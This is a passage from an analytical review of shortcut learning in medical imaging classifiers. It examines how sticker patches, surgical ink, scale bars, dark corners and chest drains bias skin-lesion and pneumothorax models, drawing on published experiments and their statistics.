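| 361 cancers, unedited | 0.886 | – | 0.839 | – |
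| The same cancers, with a pasted patch | 0.191 | – | 0.512 | – |

### An inflated specificity

On the full test set, the original network had a specificity of 0.750, or 25 false alarms for every 100 benign lesions. This figure combines lesions with and without patches. The network correctly classified almost every benign lesion with a patch, but only 53.7% of those without one. A clinic that used no patches should therefore expect about 46 false alarms per 100 benign lesions, if its patients resembled those in the unpatched images.

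The shortcut explains only part of the difference. Painting out the patches lowered specificity on the patched group from 0.999 to 0.788. With that change alone, the network's overall specificity would have been about 0.65. The rest of the drop, from 0.65 to 0.537, must have another cause. The most likely cause is that the patches accompany easier lesions, in this case children's moles.

The retrained network's results support this reading. The patches in its training photographs had been replaced with skin, so it could not have learned much from patches, yet it shows nearly the same split, 0.999 with patches and 0.586 without.

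Rieger and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their ordinary network, trained on all the images, had an AUC of 0.93 on the full test set and 0.87 on the images without patches. A second network, trained without any patched images, scored 0.93 and 0.88. It could not have learned that patches go with benign moles, yet it still did better when the test set included them. Adding thousands of easy benign cases to a test set raises the score of almost any classifier.

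A better score on patched images is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. Editing the photographs gives much stronger evidence because the mole stays the same and only the patch changes.

### Patches painted out of benign images

When Nauta and colleagues painted out the patches, the original network's probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of the benign images, with an average change of 0.268. Most of the probabilities had started close to zero, so most stayed below the threshold, but 21.1% of the images crossed it and became false alarms.

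To check whether the painting itself affected the network's predictions, Nauta and colleagues painted random ellipses of skin into test images that had never had a patch. The effect was small, with sensitivity falling from 0.902 to 0.870 and specificity rising from 0.537 to 0.559. Some of the larger individual changes came from ellipses that covered part of the lesion.

In this check, painting over skin shifted the network's output slightly towards "benign", while painting over a patch shifted it towards "malignant". Because these shifts are in opposite directions, an artefact of the painting would have reduced the measured effect of the patches, so the true effect may be a little larger.

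The retrained network classified 99.3% of these painted images as benign, compared with only 78.8% for the original network. The photographs evidently contained further evidence that the moles were harmless, which the original network had not fully learned to use. This is consistent with the earlier explanation that the patches had held back its learning about the moles. However, painted skin appeared only in benign images in the retrained network's training set, so that network could have learned to treat the painting itself as a sign of a benign mole.

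Nauta and colleagues considered this possibility and saw little evidence for it, but their own check does contain a hint. When they painted random ellipses into images without patches, the retrained network's sensitivity fell by 0.075, more than twice the original network's fall of 0.032, and its specificity rose about twice as much as the original's. Painted skin may have become a marker, though a far weaker one than the patch.

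### Patches pasted beside cancers

In the insertion test, pasting a patch beside each of the 361 cancers increased the number the original network missed from 41 to 292, reducing its sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191. The predicted probability of malignancy dropped in 98.9% of the images, and the average change (MAD) was 0.462.

The patch made the network miss 251 of the 320 cancers it had first caught, or 78%. Nauta and colleagues understate this as 69.5% of the initially correct cases, but 69.5% is the share of all 361 cancers, including the 41 that the network had missed from the start. The sensitivity of 0.191 with the patch confirms the higher figure, since a 69.5% loss would have left 98 of the 320 cancers detected, for a sensitivity of 0.27.

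Adding a patch to a cancer moved the probability much further than removing one from a harmless mole did, but the network may still have treated patches the same way in both groups. Multiplying the odds of malignancy by a fixed factor, as in the earlier calculation, lowers a mid-range probability much more than a low one. With a factor of 0.135, for example, a probability of 0.70 falls by 0.46 and one of 0.30 falls by 0.25.

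A pasted patch also hides whatever was underneath it. Nauta and colleagues tested for this by painting skin over the same areas instead. The probabilities stayed close to those for the unedited photographs, so the network was responding to the patch rather than to the loss of what it covered.

Painting skin over the same area does not control for flaws that a pasted patch may have, such as unnatural edges or lighting that does not match the rest of the photograph. A better control would have been to paste in another object or a piece of skin from another photograph. The removal test helps because it started with real stickers in unedited photographs, and removing them raised the predicted probability of malignancy almost every time. Removal and pasting have different flaws, but the results of both suggest that a patch lowers this probability.

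Neither test shows how a network would treat a real melanoma photographed beside a real sticker, because the archive has no such image. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* also added patches digitally, to 479 malignant test images, for the same reason. The exact sensitivity of 0.191 probably would not carry over to a clinic, because it depends on the threshold and on how well this particular network classifies lesions. The network does not classify them very well, since it gets 46% of ordinary benign moles wrong. But the drop in sensitivity is far too large to be explained by chance, which with 361 cancers would shift it by only a few percentage points.

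### Why retraining helped only in part

Painting the patches out of the training set nearly removed the shortcut for benign images. Removing a patch from a benign test image changed the retrained network's probability by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.268 for the original network, and only 0.6% of the images crossed the threshold.

Retraining helped much less with the cancers. A pasted patch still cut the retrained network's sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, making it miss 118 (39%) of the 303 cancers it had first caught. Retraining halved the rate of patch-induced misses but left it higher than any clinic would accept. It also lowered sensitivity on ordinary photographs from 0.902 to 0.868 across the full test set, or about 17 more missed cancers out of 492. Specificity rose at the same time, so retraining may simply have lowered the network's malignancy scores slightly, leaving fewer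 images above the same threshold.

Nauta and colleagues did not expect a network trained without patches to react to them so strongly. They suggest that the patches were unfamiliar to the network, and that networks give unreliable answers when an image contains something unlike anything in their training data.

Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain why the errors went almost entirely one way. Unfamiliar objects might be expected to push some cancers towards "benign" and others towards "malignant", but the probability of malignancy fell in 93.4% of the images. Perhaps the encoder, which had learned from everyday photographs, turned a large smooth disc into features like those of an evenly coloured mole. The effect would then have a consistent direction even though the network had never learned anything about stickers.

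Some of the patches may also have remained visible. Rieger and colleagues' method looked for colours unlike skin, so it could have missed a pale or brownish sticker, and widening the outlines would not help with a sticker that had no outline. Even a thin coloured rim left in some photographs would have appeared only beside benign moles, so a network could have learned a weaker version of the old rule.

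The pasted patches were cut from SONIC photographs, so the camera's colours and grain may also have influenced the network. The retrained network had clearly learned to recognise the moles in those photographs as benign, whether from the pigment or from the colours and grain. If it was using the colours and grain, a piece of plain skin from a SONIC photograph should have a similar effect to a patch, but none of these studies tested that.

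The covered area is unlikely to explain the misses, because hiding it made little difference in the painting control. The threshold does matter. With a patch inserted, the retrained network's scores for cancers clustered around 0.4, so a moderate average change of about 0.2 was enough to produce many misses. A lower threshold would have caught many of those cancers but raised more false alarms. It would have helped the original network less, because that network confidently classified most cancers with a patch as benign.

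The benign images do not settle whether the retrained network still associated patches with harmless moles. If it did, removing a patch should have raised the predicted probability of malignancy, which happened in only 40.4% of the images. But that probability was near zero with or without the patch, so there was little room for a change to show. And if the painted skin that replaced the patch was itself a weak benign-class marker, the edit replaced one such marker with another.

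Nauta and colleagues proposed looking at which types of patch cause the largest drops and which parts of the image the network relies on. A more direct test would be to paste in objects whose colour and shape never occur in the archive. If a blue square had the same effect as a SONIC sticker, unfamiliarity would be the better explanation. If only SONIC stickers had that effect, the network would probably have learned about them from something the painting left behind.

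### Newer networks

VGG16 was already an old design in 2021, and its frozen encoder had not been trained on skin images, so newer networks may be less easily misled.

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports results for the more recent EfficientNet-B4, trained on ISIC images with patches. Its accuracy was 79.0% overall, 87.5% on images with patches and 61.5% on images without them, so the overall figure again overstates how well the network did on unpatched images. The gap between patched and unpatched images alone cannot show how much the network relied on the patch, because the children's moles may have been easier for this network too.

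Xiang and colleagues repeated the more informative test, pasting patches beside cancers, with a classifier that works quite differently from VGG16. First, a vision-language model generates short text descriptions of features in the training photographs. A large general-purpose encoder, trained on captioned images from the web, then scores how well each description matches a given photograph. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of those scores to make the diagnosis.

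One advantage of this design is that people can read the descriptions. For the ISIC images, they included "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture", although Xiang and colleagues had not told the model to look for stickers. (It had learned to write its descriptions from photographs of plants and animals.)

The newer encoder offered little protection. Inserting a patch made the classifier miss 74.9% of the malignant test images it had first classified correctly. The comparable figure for Nauta and colleagues' original network is 78%, not 69.5%, because Xiang and colleagues counted only the cancers that their classifier had caught. The two figures are close even though the systems have little in common except that, in both, the encoder stayed fixed and only the last stage learned from the skin images. Neither experiment tested an encoder trained on large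 numbers of skin photographs. Such an encoder might recognise melanomas well enough to resist a patch more often, but it would also have more opportunity to learn about stickers if its training images included SONIC's.

Xiang and colleagues do not report painting skin over the areas their patches covered, so the pasting itself could have caused some of the misses they counted. Nauta and colleagues' control suggests that hiding the skin under a patch contributes little to the misses, at least for VGG16.

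They also tried to weaken the shortcut by removing patched photographs from the training set. They picked the ten groups of descriptions that best separated SONIC images from the others, removed the 6,463 photographs that matched those descriptions most strongly, and retrained the last stage. Of the removed photographs, 95.5% came from SONIC. The filter found 83.4% of the SONIC images in the training set, leaving roughly 1,200.

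After the filter removed five out of every six SONIC photographs, inserted patches still turned 59.9% of the correctly diagnosed cancers into misses. The improvement of 15 percentage points is real but small for the number of photographs removed. A likely reason is that the remaining 1,200 were all benign, so the training set still had no malignant image with a patch to contradict the shortcut.

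## Ink, rulers and scale bars beside skin lesions

The SONIC researchers stuck a coloured dot below every mole they had chosen, suspicious or not. In ordinary clinics, doctors draw on the skin around a lesion or lay a ruler beside it mainly when it worries them, so ink and rulers tend to appear in photographs of cancers, which makes them disease-class markers. By the earlier odds calculation, they should cause false alarms when present and could contribute to missed cancers when absent. Experiments provide good evidence for the false alarms but much less for the missed cancers.

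### Why doctors mark suspicious lesions

Doctors often outline a lesion with a surgical pen before it is removed, typically in gentian violet, a purple dye. *Skin Deep Unlearning*, a paper on making melanoma classifiers less sensitive to ink and rulers, describes them as visual aids that show a lesion's location and size.

If a doctor marks a lesion before photographing it, the ink in the picture indicates the doctor's suspicion. A classifier can then score well partly by relying on the ink, which doesn't help a patient whom no doctor has examined. Doctors also remove many moles that turn out to be benign, so ink appears in some benign images too. Its likelihood ratio should therefore be less extreme than that of the SONIC dots, which never appear beside a cancer in the archive.

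Surgical markings may be linked to severity even among melanomas. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network for distinguishing melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin from those still in the top layer. Its developers kept images with surgical markings and mention a theoretical risk that doctors had outlined the thicker, more suspicious tumours.

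### Surgical ink on 130 lesions

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a classifier with European approval as a medical device. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. The researchers, a group based in Heidelberg, photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, marked the skin with gentian violet, and photographed the same lesions again. They then made a third set by cropping the images by hand to leave out the ink. (The counts of false alarms below follow from the published percentages.)

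| Images of the same 130 lesions | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| Marked with ink | 100% | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink raised the melanoma scores and more than tripled the false alarms, each of which could lead to a needless biopsy. It also raised the score of the one melanoma the classifier had missed above the threshold. This is a cleaner experiment than pasting stickers into photographs, because the ink was real and the lesions were the same before and after.

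The AUC fell only slightly while specificity nearly halved. When every lesion has ink, most of the scores rise together, so the melanomas still mostly rank above the moles and a higher threshold would remove many of the false alarms. This would not work in a clinic where doctors mark only some lesions, because a harmless mole with ink could score higher than a melanoma without it. An AUC calculated on images that are all marked, or all unmarked, does not measure this effect.

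Cropping did more than undo the effect of the ink. The cropped images produced 3 false alarms and the unmarked ones 17, although neither set contained ink. Perhaps something else near the edges, such as hair or shadow, had been raising the scores. Cropping also makes the lesion fill more of the picture, so if the software shrinks every picture to a fixed size, the network receives more of the lesion's detail. Only the recovery from 45.8% to 84.1% can safely be attributed to the absence of ink.

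It is less clear why the classifier responded to ink as it did. Winkler, Fink and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common in the melanoma images used to train it, which fits how doctors work. Another possibility is that the classifier responded to ink because it resembles a blue-white veil, a hazy area found in some melanomas. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026), a set of labels for stray objects in public skin images, lists this veil among the things that annotators most often confuse with ink. A network that had learned this genuine sign of melanoma might therefore respond to purple dye even if it had never seen a surgical pen mark.

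### Six scale bars

The Heidelberg group next looked at scale bars, the small printed rulers that show size in a dermoscopic image. In 2021, Winkler, Sies and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer-pro, a classifier sold by the German company FotoFinder and trained on more than 150,000 images. They again used 107 moles and 23 melanomas, probably the same ones as in the earlier study, since both studies have the same trial registration. They digitally added six scale bars from different manufacturers, one at a time, and kept a seventh set without any bar, for a total of 910 images.

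Without a scale bar, the classifier correctly identified 20 of the 23 melanomas (87.0% sensitivity) and 94 of the 107 moles (87.9% specificity). Four of the six scale bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, which raised the number of moles misclassified as melanoma from 13 to between 60 and all 107.

The other two bars caused no significant fall in specificity, so the design of the bar matters. A clinic that uses one manufacturer's equipment may have the same bar on every photograph. Depending on the manufacturer, that bar could have almost no effect or could make the classifier flag nearly everyone.

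Both Heidelberg papers advise doctors to keep ink and scale bars out of images meant for a classifier, although the second allows scale bars if developers have taken specific measures against their effects. *Skin Deep Unlearning* accepts that keeping them out would solve the problem, but calls it highly unrealistic to change every dermatologist's habits and points out that doctors might do their own work less well without these aids.

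### Why sensitivity hardly moved

Across the scale-bar images, sensitivity stayed between 87% and 95.7%, with no significant change for any bar. This is largely what we would expect if the classifier associated scale bars with melanoma. If a bar multiplied the predicted odds of melanoma by 6, a mole with a score of 0.20 would rise to 0.60 and become a false alarm at a threshold of 0.5. A melanoma at 0.80 would rise to 0.96, but the classifier was already calling it malignant. Only melanomas that scored below the threshold without a bar could change the sensitivity, and there were only three.

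The study was also too small to detect modest changes. Each of the 23 melanomas accounts for 4.3 percentage points, so the whole range from 87% to 95.7% is a difference of two melanomas. The classifier in the ink study caught 22 of 23 melanomas when there were no ink markings. If the lesions were the same in both studies, a different software version or set of photographs changed sensitivity as much as any scale bar did.

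Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor can't explain all of the results, however. It would leave the order of the lesions unchanged, so the AUC would have stayed at 0.953, but two of the bars lowered it significantly, one to 0.848 and the other to 0.520, which is barely better than guessing. Sensitivity never went above 95.7%, so even with the bar that made the classifier flag all 107 moles, it must have missed at least one melanoma, which therefore scored lower than every mole.

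So some scale bars seem to have interfered with how the network processed the lesion itself. A sensitivity of about 90% is not reassuring in that case, because a program that flagged 90% of images at random would have the same sensitivity.

### Rulers and dark corners

The warning about rulers predates the Heidelberg experiments. Researchers usually trace it to *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), in which Narla, Kuprel and colleagues reported that their classifier was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant when a ruler was in the picture. They attributed this to the training images, where rulers were more common beside malignant lesions, but they had not run a controlled test. The scale-bar study later ran one, using digital bars instead of physical rulers.

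Rulers are common enough to matter as a confounder. Gómez-Martínez and colleagues found ruler markings in 20.3% of 19,000 images from ISIC-2019, a widely used training collection. They counted any visible part of a scale, even a single line at the edge, so the ruler is barely noticeable in some of these images.

Dark corners are even more common, appearing in 32.7% of the same images. They occur when the camera captures the edge of the dermoscope's round lens, which depends mainly on the zoom, the setup of the instrument and any later cropping. A large lesion can make them unavoidable, because zooming in far enough to remove the corners would cut off part of the lesion. This may be one reason they often appear with melanomas, which tend to be larger than ordinary moles.

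Dark corners are strongly associated with melanoma in at least one dataset. *Dermoscopic dark corner artifacts removal* (Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) started from a collection with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. Its counts imply that 2,062 of the melanoma images (about 42%) had dark corners, compared with 569 of the others (about 12%). An ideal classifier trained on that collection would multiply the odds of melanoma by 3.6 when an image had dark corners, which would raise a score from 0.30 to 0.61.

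Pewton and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which Sies and colleagues found that small and medium dark corners made little difference to Moleanalyzer-pro, a marketed classifier, but large ones significantly lowered its specificity. The measured harm was false alarms, as with ink and scale bars. All three experiments come from the same group and almost certainly involve versions of one product, so other marketed classifiers may respond differently.

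An experiment by Pewton and colleagues suggests that dark corners can cause false alarms even without a learned shortcut. They trained a network on images without dark corners, so it could not have learned to associate the corners with melanoma, and tested it on images that all had them. Adding artificial dark corners to the training images improved the results, mainly because the network correctly classified more of the lesions that were not melanoma. Pewton and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore corners it might otherwise have mistaken for melanoma, though more varied training images might have helped in any case.

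A dark area at the edge of the picture may look like a large, heavily pigmented lesion, and Gómez-Martínez and colleagues' annotators could mistake such a lesion for a dark corner. If the two do look alike, removing the statistical link from the training data would not be enough, because the network would also need training images of dark corners beside harmless lesions.

### When ink counted against melanoma

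In the training images for the 2019 ISIC Grand Challenge, a competition for skin lesion classifiers, pen marks were instead more common beside actinic keratoses and basal cell carcinomas. An actinic keratosis is a rough patch of sun-damaged skin that can turn into cancer. Basal cell carcinoma is a common skin cancer that rarely spreads.

Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) published the results of the challenge in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. In a conference talk, *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) reports from these results that average sensitivity was 0.70 for melanoma, but only 0.53 for melanomas with pen marks. It was 0.80 for melanomas on the palms and soles, where lesions in the training images were more often melanomas.

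The classifiers in the challenge chose between several diagnoses, so a melanoma counts as missed in these figures even if a classifier called it another kind of cancer. The share of marked melanomas declared harmless may therefore be lower than the 47% implied by the figure of 0.53, and a doctor might well have removed some of the missed ones anyway. The comparison is also between different lesions, unlike in the Heidelberg experiments, so the marked melanomas may have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

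Still, if networks responded to ink only because purple dye resembles a sign of melanoma, pen marks should have raised sensitivity here too. Sensitivity was lower instead, which suggests that what a network learns about ink depends on which diagnosis the ink accompanied in its training images. The same surgical pen could lead one classifier to raise false alarms and another to miss melanomas.

### Melanomas with no ink or ruler

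A phone photo that someone takes at home of a worrying mole will probably show no ink. If a classifier has learned to associate ink with melanoma, it would likely treat the unmarked skin as evidence that the mole is harmless.

The dark-corner counts suggest how large this effect might be. In that collection, 58% of the melanomas and 88% of the other lesions had no dark corners, so their absence multiplies the odds of melanoma by only 0.66. A melanoma scored at 0.55 based on its appearance and the prevalence would drop below a threshold of 0.5, while one scored at 0.70 would drop to 0.61 and stay above it. A missing marker with these frequencies would therefore cause a model to miss only borderline melanomas. A larger effect would require the marker to appear on nearly every training melanoma, and nobody has shown this for ink or rulers.

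The ink study gives little evidence that the classifier misses melanomas because ink is absent. The classifier caught 22 of the 23 melanomas in the unmarked photographs. It caught the remaining one when ink was present, as the theory predicts, but it also caught all 23 in the cropped images, which had no ink. With so few melanomas, the study cannot rule out a modest effect.

The same product does miss many melanomas in ordinary photographs. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, Vollmer, Winkler and colleagues (2025) tested Moleanalyzer-pro on two photographs of each of 350 lesions, one taken through a dermoscope and one ordinary close-up. Of these lesions, 195 were malignant or premalignant, including 106 melanomas.

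| Type of photograph | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Melanomas missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermoscopic | 88.2% | 69.0% | 0.866 | 8 of 106 |
| Close-up | 60.5% | 79.4% | 0.780 | 38 of 106 |

Only 39 of the close-ups came from smartphones, and professionals took them. The classifier had a sensitivity of 65.2% and a specificity of 100% on these images, but both figures are rough because the group was so small. Patients' own pictures could easily be worse. Three of the seven researchers had received honoraria from FotoFinder, but a conflict of interest is unlikely to explain results this unfavourable to the company's product.

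Scores were markedly lower for most kinds of lesion in the close-ups, but the experiment does not show that the absence of ink caused the misses. Vollmer and colleagues cropped the close-ups to reduce skin markings and dark edges, but these images also lacked the fine pigment patterns that a dermoscope reveals and that the network had learned to use. Either change could have lowered the scores, and the loss of detail is the more obvious explanation.

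The results at a lower threshold also point to lost information. Vollmer and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.31 best balanced false negatives and false positives on the close-ups. Sensitivity rose to 69.7% and specificity fell to 74.8%. Even with a threshold fitted to the test images, the classifier detected far fewer cancers than it did with the dermoscopic photographs. If the missing markers had only lowered every score by a similar amount, a new threshold should have recovered most of the difference.

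A direct test would require photographing the same melanomas in the same way with and without ink, and using many more than the 23 in Heidelberg. Short of that, researchers could use a newer dataset, ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark*, which pairs a close-up with a dermoscopic photograph of each lesion and includes an automatic score for how likely each image is to contain skin markings or pen ink. Comparing marked and unmarked melanomas within each type of photograph would separate the effect of ink from that of the camera, but not from differences between the lesions that doctors mark and those they leave alone.

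## Chest drains and the untreated collapsed lung

In some public X-ray collections, most images of a collapsed lung also show a chest drain. By the earlier odds calculation, this is common enough for classifiers to miss many collapsed lungs that have no drain. Several groups have measured how well classifiers work on X-rays without a drain.

In a pneumothorax, air outside the lung makes it collapse partly or completely. On a radiograph, the edge of the lung shows as a fine line with plain black beyond it. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, a review of AI tools, notes that the condition can arise spontaneously or follow an injury, infection or medical procedure. In a tension pneumothorax, the trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe towards the other side of the chest, and without treatment the circulation can fail.

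Doctors may watch a small pneumothorax, but they often treat a larger one by inserting a chest drain to let the air out. A drain on the X-ray therefore usually means that someone has already found the collapsed lung. A patient with a collapsed lung and no drain may be under observation, or nobody may have noticed the collapse.

A detection program could move urgent films to the front of the queue. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) found that films with a pneumothorax at a Munich hospital waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. A program that relied on drains would tend to put treated patients ahead of untreated ones.

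### A radiologist's review of the misses

A radiologist discovered the drain shortcut while looking through a classifier's mistakes. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known network for chest radiographs. Its training data came from ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 films from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Software had extracted labels for 14 conditions from the radiologists' reports, including pneumothorax, but there was no label for chest drains.

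The radiologist reviewed examples of the network's false positives and false negatives and noticed that pneumothoraces without drains were unusually common among the false negatives. He then recorded which pneumothorax films in the test set had a drain, and the team calculated separate results for films with and without drains. The sensitivities below come from the fuller version that Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) published under the same title.

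| Pneumothorax films | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 | – |
| With a drain (80%) | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The sensitivities are for a very low threshold, at which the network wrongly flags half of the films without a pneumothorax. Even so, it missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain, compared with 1% of those with one. A hospital would have to set the threshold much higher to limit false alarms, and the network would then miss more pneumothoraces of both kinds.

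The positive predictive value is the share of flagged films that really show the disease. Part of its fall from 0.90 to 0.60 may come from the size of the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues do not explain which films without a pneumothorax they counted in each group. If they counted the same ones both times, the value would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.69 even for a network that detected both kinds equally well, because there are only a quarter as many true cases and the same number of false alarms.

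The 80% figure is also a little doubtful. If both comparisons used the same negative films, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of the two groups' AUCs, which is 0.91, not 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit better. Either the negative films differed between the groups or fewer than 80% of the pneumothorax films had a drain. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is large in either case.

### Hidden stratification

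Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this kind of problem hidden stratification, where a dataset contains unrecognised subgroups of cases that can affect a model's training, its measured performance and patients' outcomes. The label "pneumothorax" covered both treated and untreated patients, and the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on the larger, treated group.

A classifier may do badly on a subgroup because of a shortcut, but also because the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor or its signs are subtle. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but 90.0% for subtle fractures. Another network, trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of the limbs, had an AUC of 0.98 for films with metal implants and 0.76 for those with worn joints. Implants were much rarer than worn joints, so the number of examples cannot explain that difference. Metal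 is easy to see, and the original labels had missed many of the worn joints.

The lower AUC for films without drains doesn't prove that the network used the drain. Radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the gap. The SONIC photographs had a similar problem, because children's moles were easier to classify with or without a sticker. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to either compare collapses of the same size or test the network on films that show a drain but no pneumothorax.

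### The same gap in a second collection

In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with new networks. They trained the networks on films from Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on CheXpert and NIH films. Every test had 300 films with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of pneumothorax films with a drain changed between tests.

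| Pneumothorax films in the test | CheXpert, 4,000 training films | CheXpert, 24,000 training films | NIH, 4,000 training films | NIH, 24,000 training films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

(The figures are AUCs, averaged over three random draws of the training films.)

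Training on six times as many films of the same kind raised every score but only slightly narrowed the gap between films with and without drains, from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on the NIH films. The networks still depended almost as much on whatever separates the two groups.

Two data science students with no experience of medical images labelled the drains in CheXpert. They learned what drains look like from published guides, labelled the films independently and discussed their disagreements, discarding any films they could not settle. Random mistakes would have mixed films with and without drains, making the gap look smaller. Discarding the unclear films could have made it look larger, because the remaining drains would be the obvious ones. The NIH labels came from Oakden-Rayner, and the gap was wider there, so the students' inexperience cannot explain the whole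 gap.

These AUCs may understate the number of misses. None of the films in the test without drains had a drain to raise its score, so scores would fall for healthy and diseased patients alike. AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it would change little, but more untreated patients would fall below a fixed threshold. Kina and Petersen tried to correct this shift by recalibration. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold measures misses more directly. Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020) reported in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* that an otherwise strong model by Majkowska and colleagues lost 13.2% of its sensitivity on films without tubes.

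### Large collapses that the network could not see

In *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022) tested a public version of CheXNet on 6,258 chest X-rays from Munich, taken with patients lying on their backs. Annotators had recorded any tubes and the widest distance between the lung and the chest wall, which helps to separate the effect of the drain from the effect of the pneumothorax's size.

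When the test set contained only untreated pneumothoraces without a drain and lungs with a drain but no pneumothorax, relying on the drain always gave the wrong answer. The AUC was 0.593 for gaps under 1 cm, 0.483 for gaps of 1 to 2 cm and 0.550 for gaps over 2 cm. The last two are statistically no better than guessing. When the pneumothorax cases had drains and the others did not, the AUC was between 0.801 and 0.875, depending on size.

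This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than the difference between 0.94 and 0.77. Collapses of more than 2 cm are not subtle, yet the network could not tell them from expanded lungs with a tube. Some doubt remains about the comparison films, because a patient with a tube may have a little leftover air that is invisible on the radiograph. But that could hardly explain such a large drop in performance across every size of collapse.

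The test was also deliberately hard. Only 13% of the Munich patients without a pneumothorax had a tube, so a hospital would rarely face a choice between an untreated collapse and a healthy lung with a drain. When it does, the likely result is an error in both directions. (*Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes among the common sources of false alarms.)

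The emergency department is a more ordinary setting, and its patients, who arrive untreated, are the ones CheXNet would be meant to help. Rudolph and colleagues also tested the network on 563 upright films from an emergency department, all free of tubes and other foreign material. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.719, compared with 0.889 in the original publication. On the same films, radiologists in training reached 0.964 and trainee doctors from other specialties reached 0.837. The missing drains may not explain all of the network's deficit, because the films came from a hospital that was new to it, while the doctors were judging films like those they see every day.

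### Two systems that kept their accuracy

Other systems have done far better on films without drains. Annalise.ai, a company in Sydney, sells Annalise CXR, which looks for up to 124 findings on a chest radiograph. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested it on 2,557 studies from Australia and the United States. Three specialist chest radiologists, who had access to earlier and later scans, decided which patients had a pneumothorax.

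| | All studies | No drain | Patient lying or half-sitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pneumothorax: AUC | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.968 |
| Simple pneumothorax: cases | 166 | 65 | 64 |
| Tension pneumothorax: AUC | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Tension pneumothorax: cases | 49 | 39 | 19 |

The drain would have been a useful clue in this test because, going by the counts, about 61% of the simple pneumothoraces had one, compared with 7% of the other studies. Yet the program ranked the patients just as well when the researchers left out every study with a drain. They had decided beforehand that a drop of more than 0.05 in AUC would matter clinically, and the results ruled out a drop of that size in every subgroup.

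Annalise.ai funded the study, and nine of its eleven authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner was also an author and declared no conflict of interest. His involvement is somewhat reassuring because he had helped to expose the problem. None of the test patients were in the training data, but they came from the same population, as Seah and colleagues point out, so the result might not hold at other hospitals.

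The study also reports only AUCs. If the program lowered every score slightly when there was no drain, the AUC for the "no drain" group would not show it, and the study has no equivalent of the Munich comparison between untreated patients and healthy ones with tubes. The AUC of 0.986 without any drains shows that the program can recognise the collapsed lung itself, but not whether it also gives some weight to the drain.

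Graf and colleagues, most of whom worked for IBM, describe a more direct approach. IBM Watson Health Imaging built a system in which one part detects pneumothorax and a separate network detects chest tubes. On a public test set, the pneumothorax part had an AUC of 0.960 for films with tubes and 0.948 for films without. CheXNet's AUC on the same test set fell from 0.914 with tubes to 0.816 without. Only 39 of the 195 pneumothoraces had no tube, so the figures for untreated patients are rather imprecise.

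The team then looked for pneumothoraces that radiologists had overlooked. They ran the system on 20,000 chest X-ray studies and used another program to read the reports. The system flagged a study if it detected a pneumothorax but no tube, and the report did not mention a pneumothorax. It flagged 62 studies, and a radiologist confirmed a missed pneumothorax in nine of them.

Nine in 62 is a modest yield, but a radiologist can check 62 studies quickly, and a potentially dangerous condition was missing from those nine patients' reports. Nobody checked the other 19,938 studies, so the system's sensitivity for such cases is unknown. Detecting the drain explicitly is sensible because it lets the system set aside patients whose doctors already know about the collapsed lung, without treating the drain as evidence of one.

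### Why richer labels might help

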